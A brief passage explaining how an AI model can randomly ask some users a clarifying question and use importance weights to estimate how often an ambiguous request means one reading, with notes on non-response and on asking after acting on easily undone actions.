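To check, the assistant can ask a random few of the users it would not otherwise have asked, and record the probability of asking. Asking one in twenty adds 40 questions here. About four of those users will say they mean the client, and with an importance weight of 20 they represent 80 people. Adding the 100 from the unclear cases recovers the true 18 per cent, with a standard error of about four points. The weights cannot correct for users who ignore the question. For actions that are easy to undo, the assistant can ask these extra questions after acting, which avoids delaying the work, though some people will then accept a result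 they would not have chosen.
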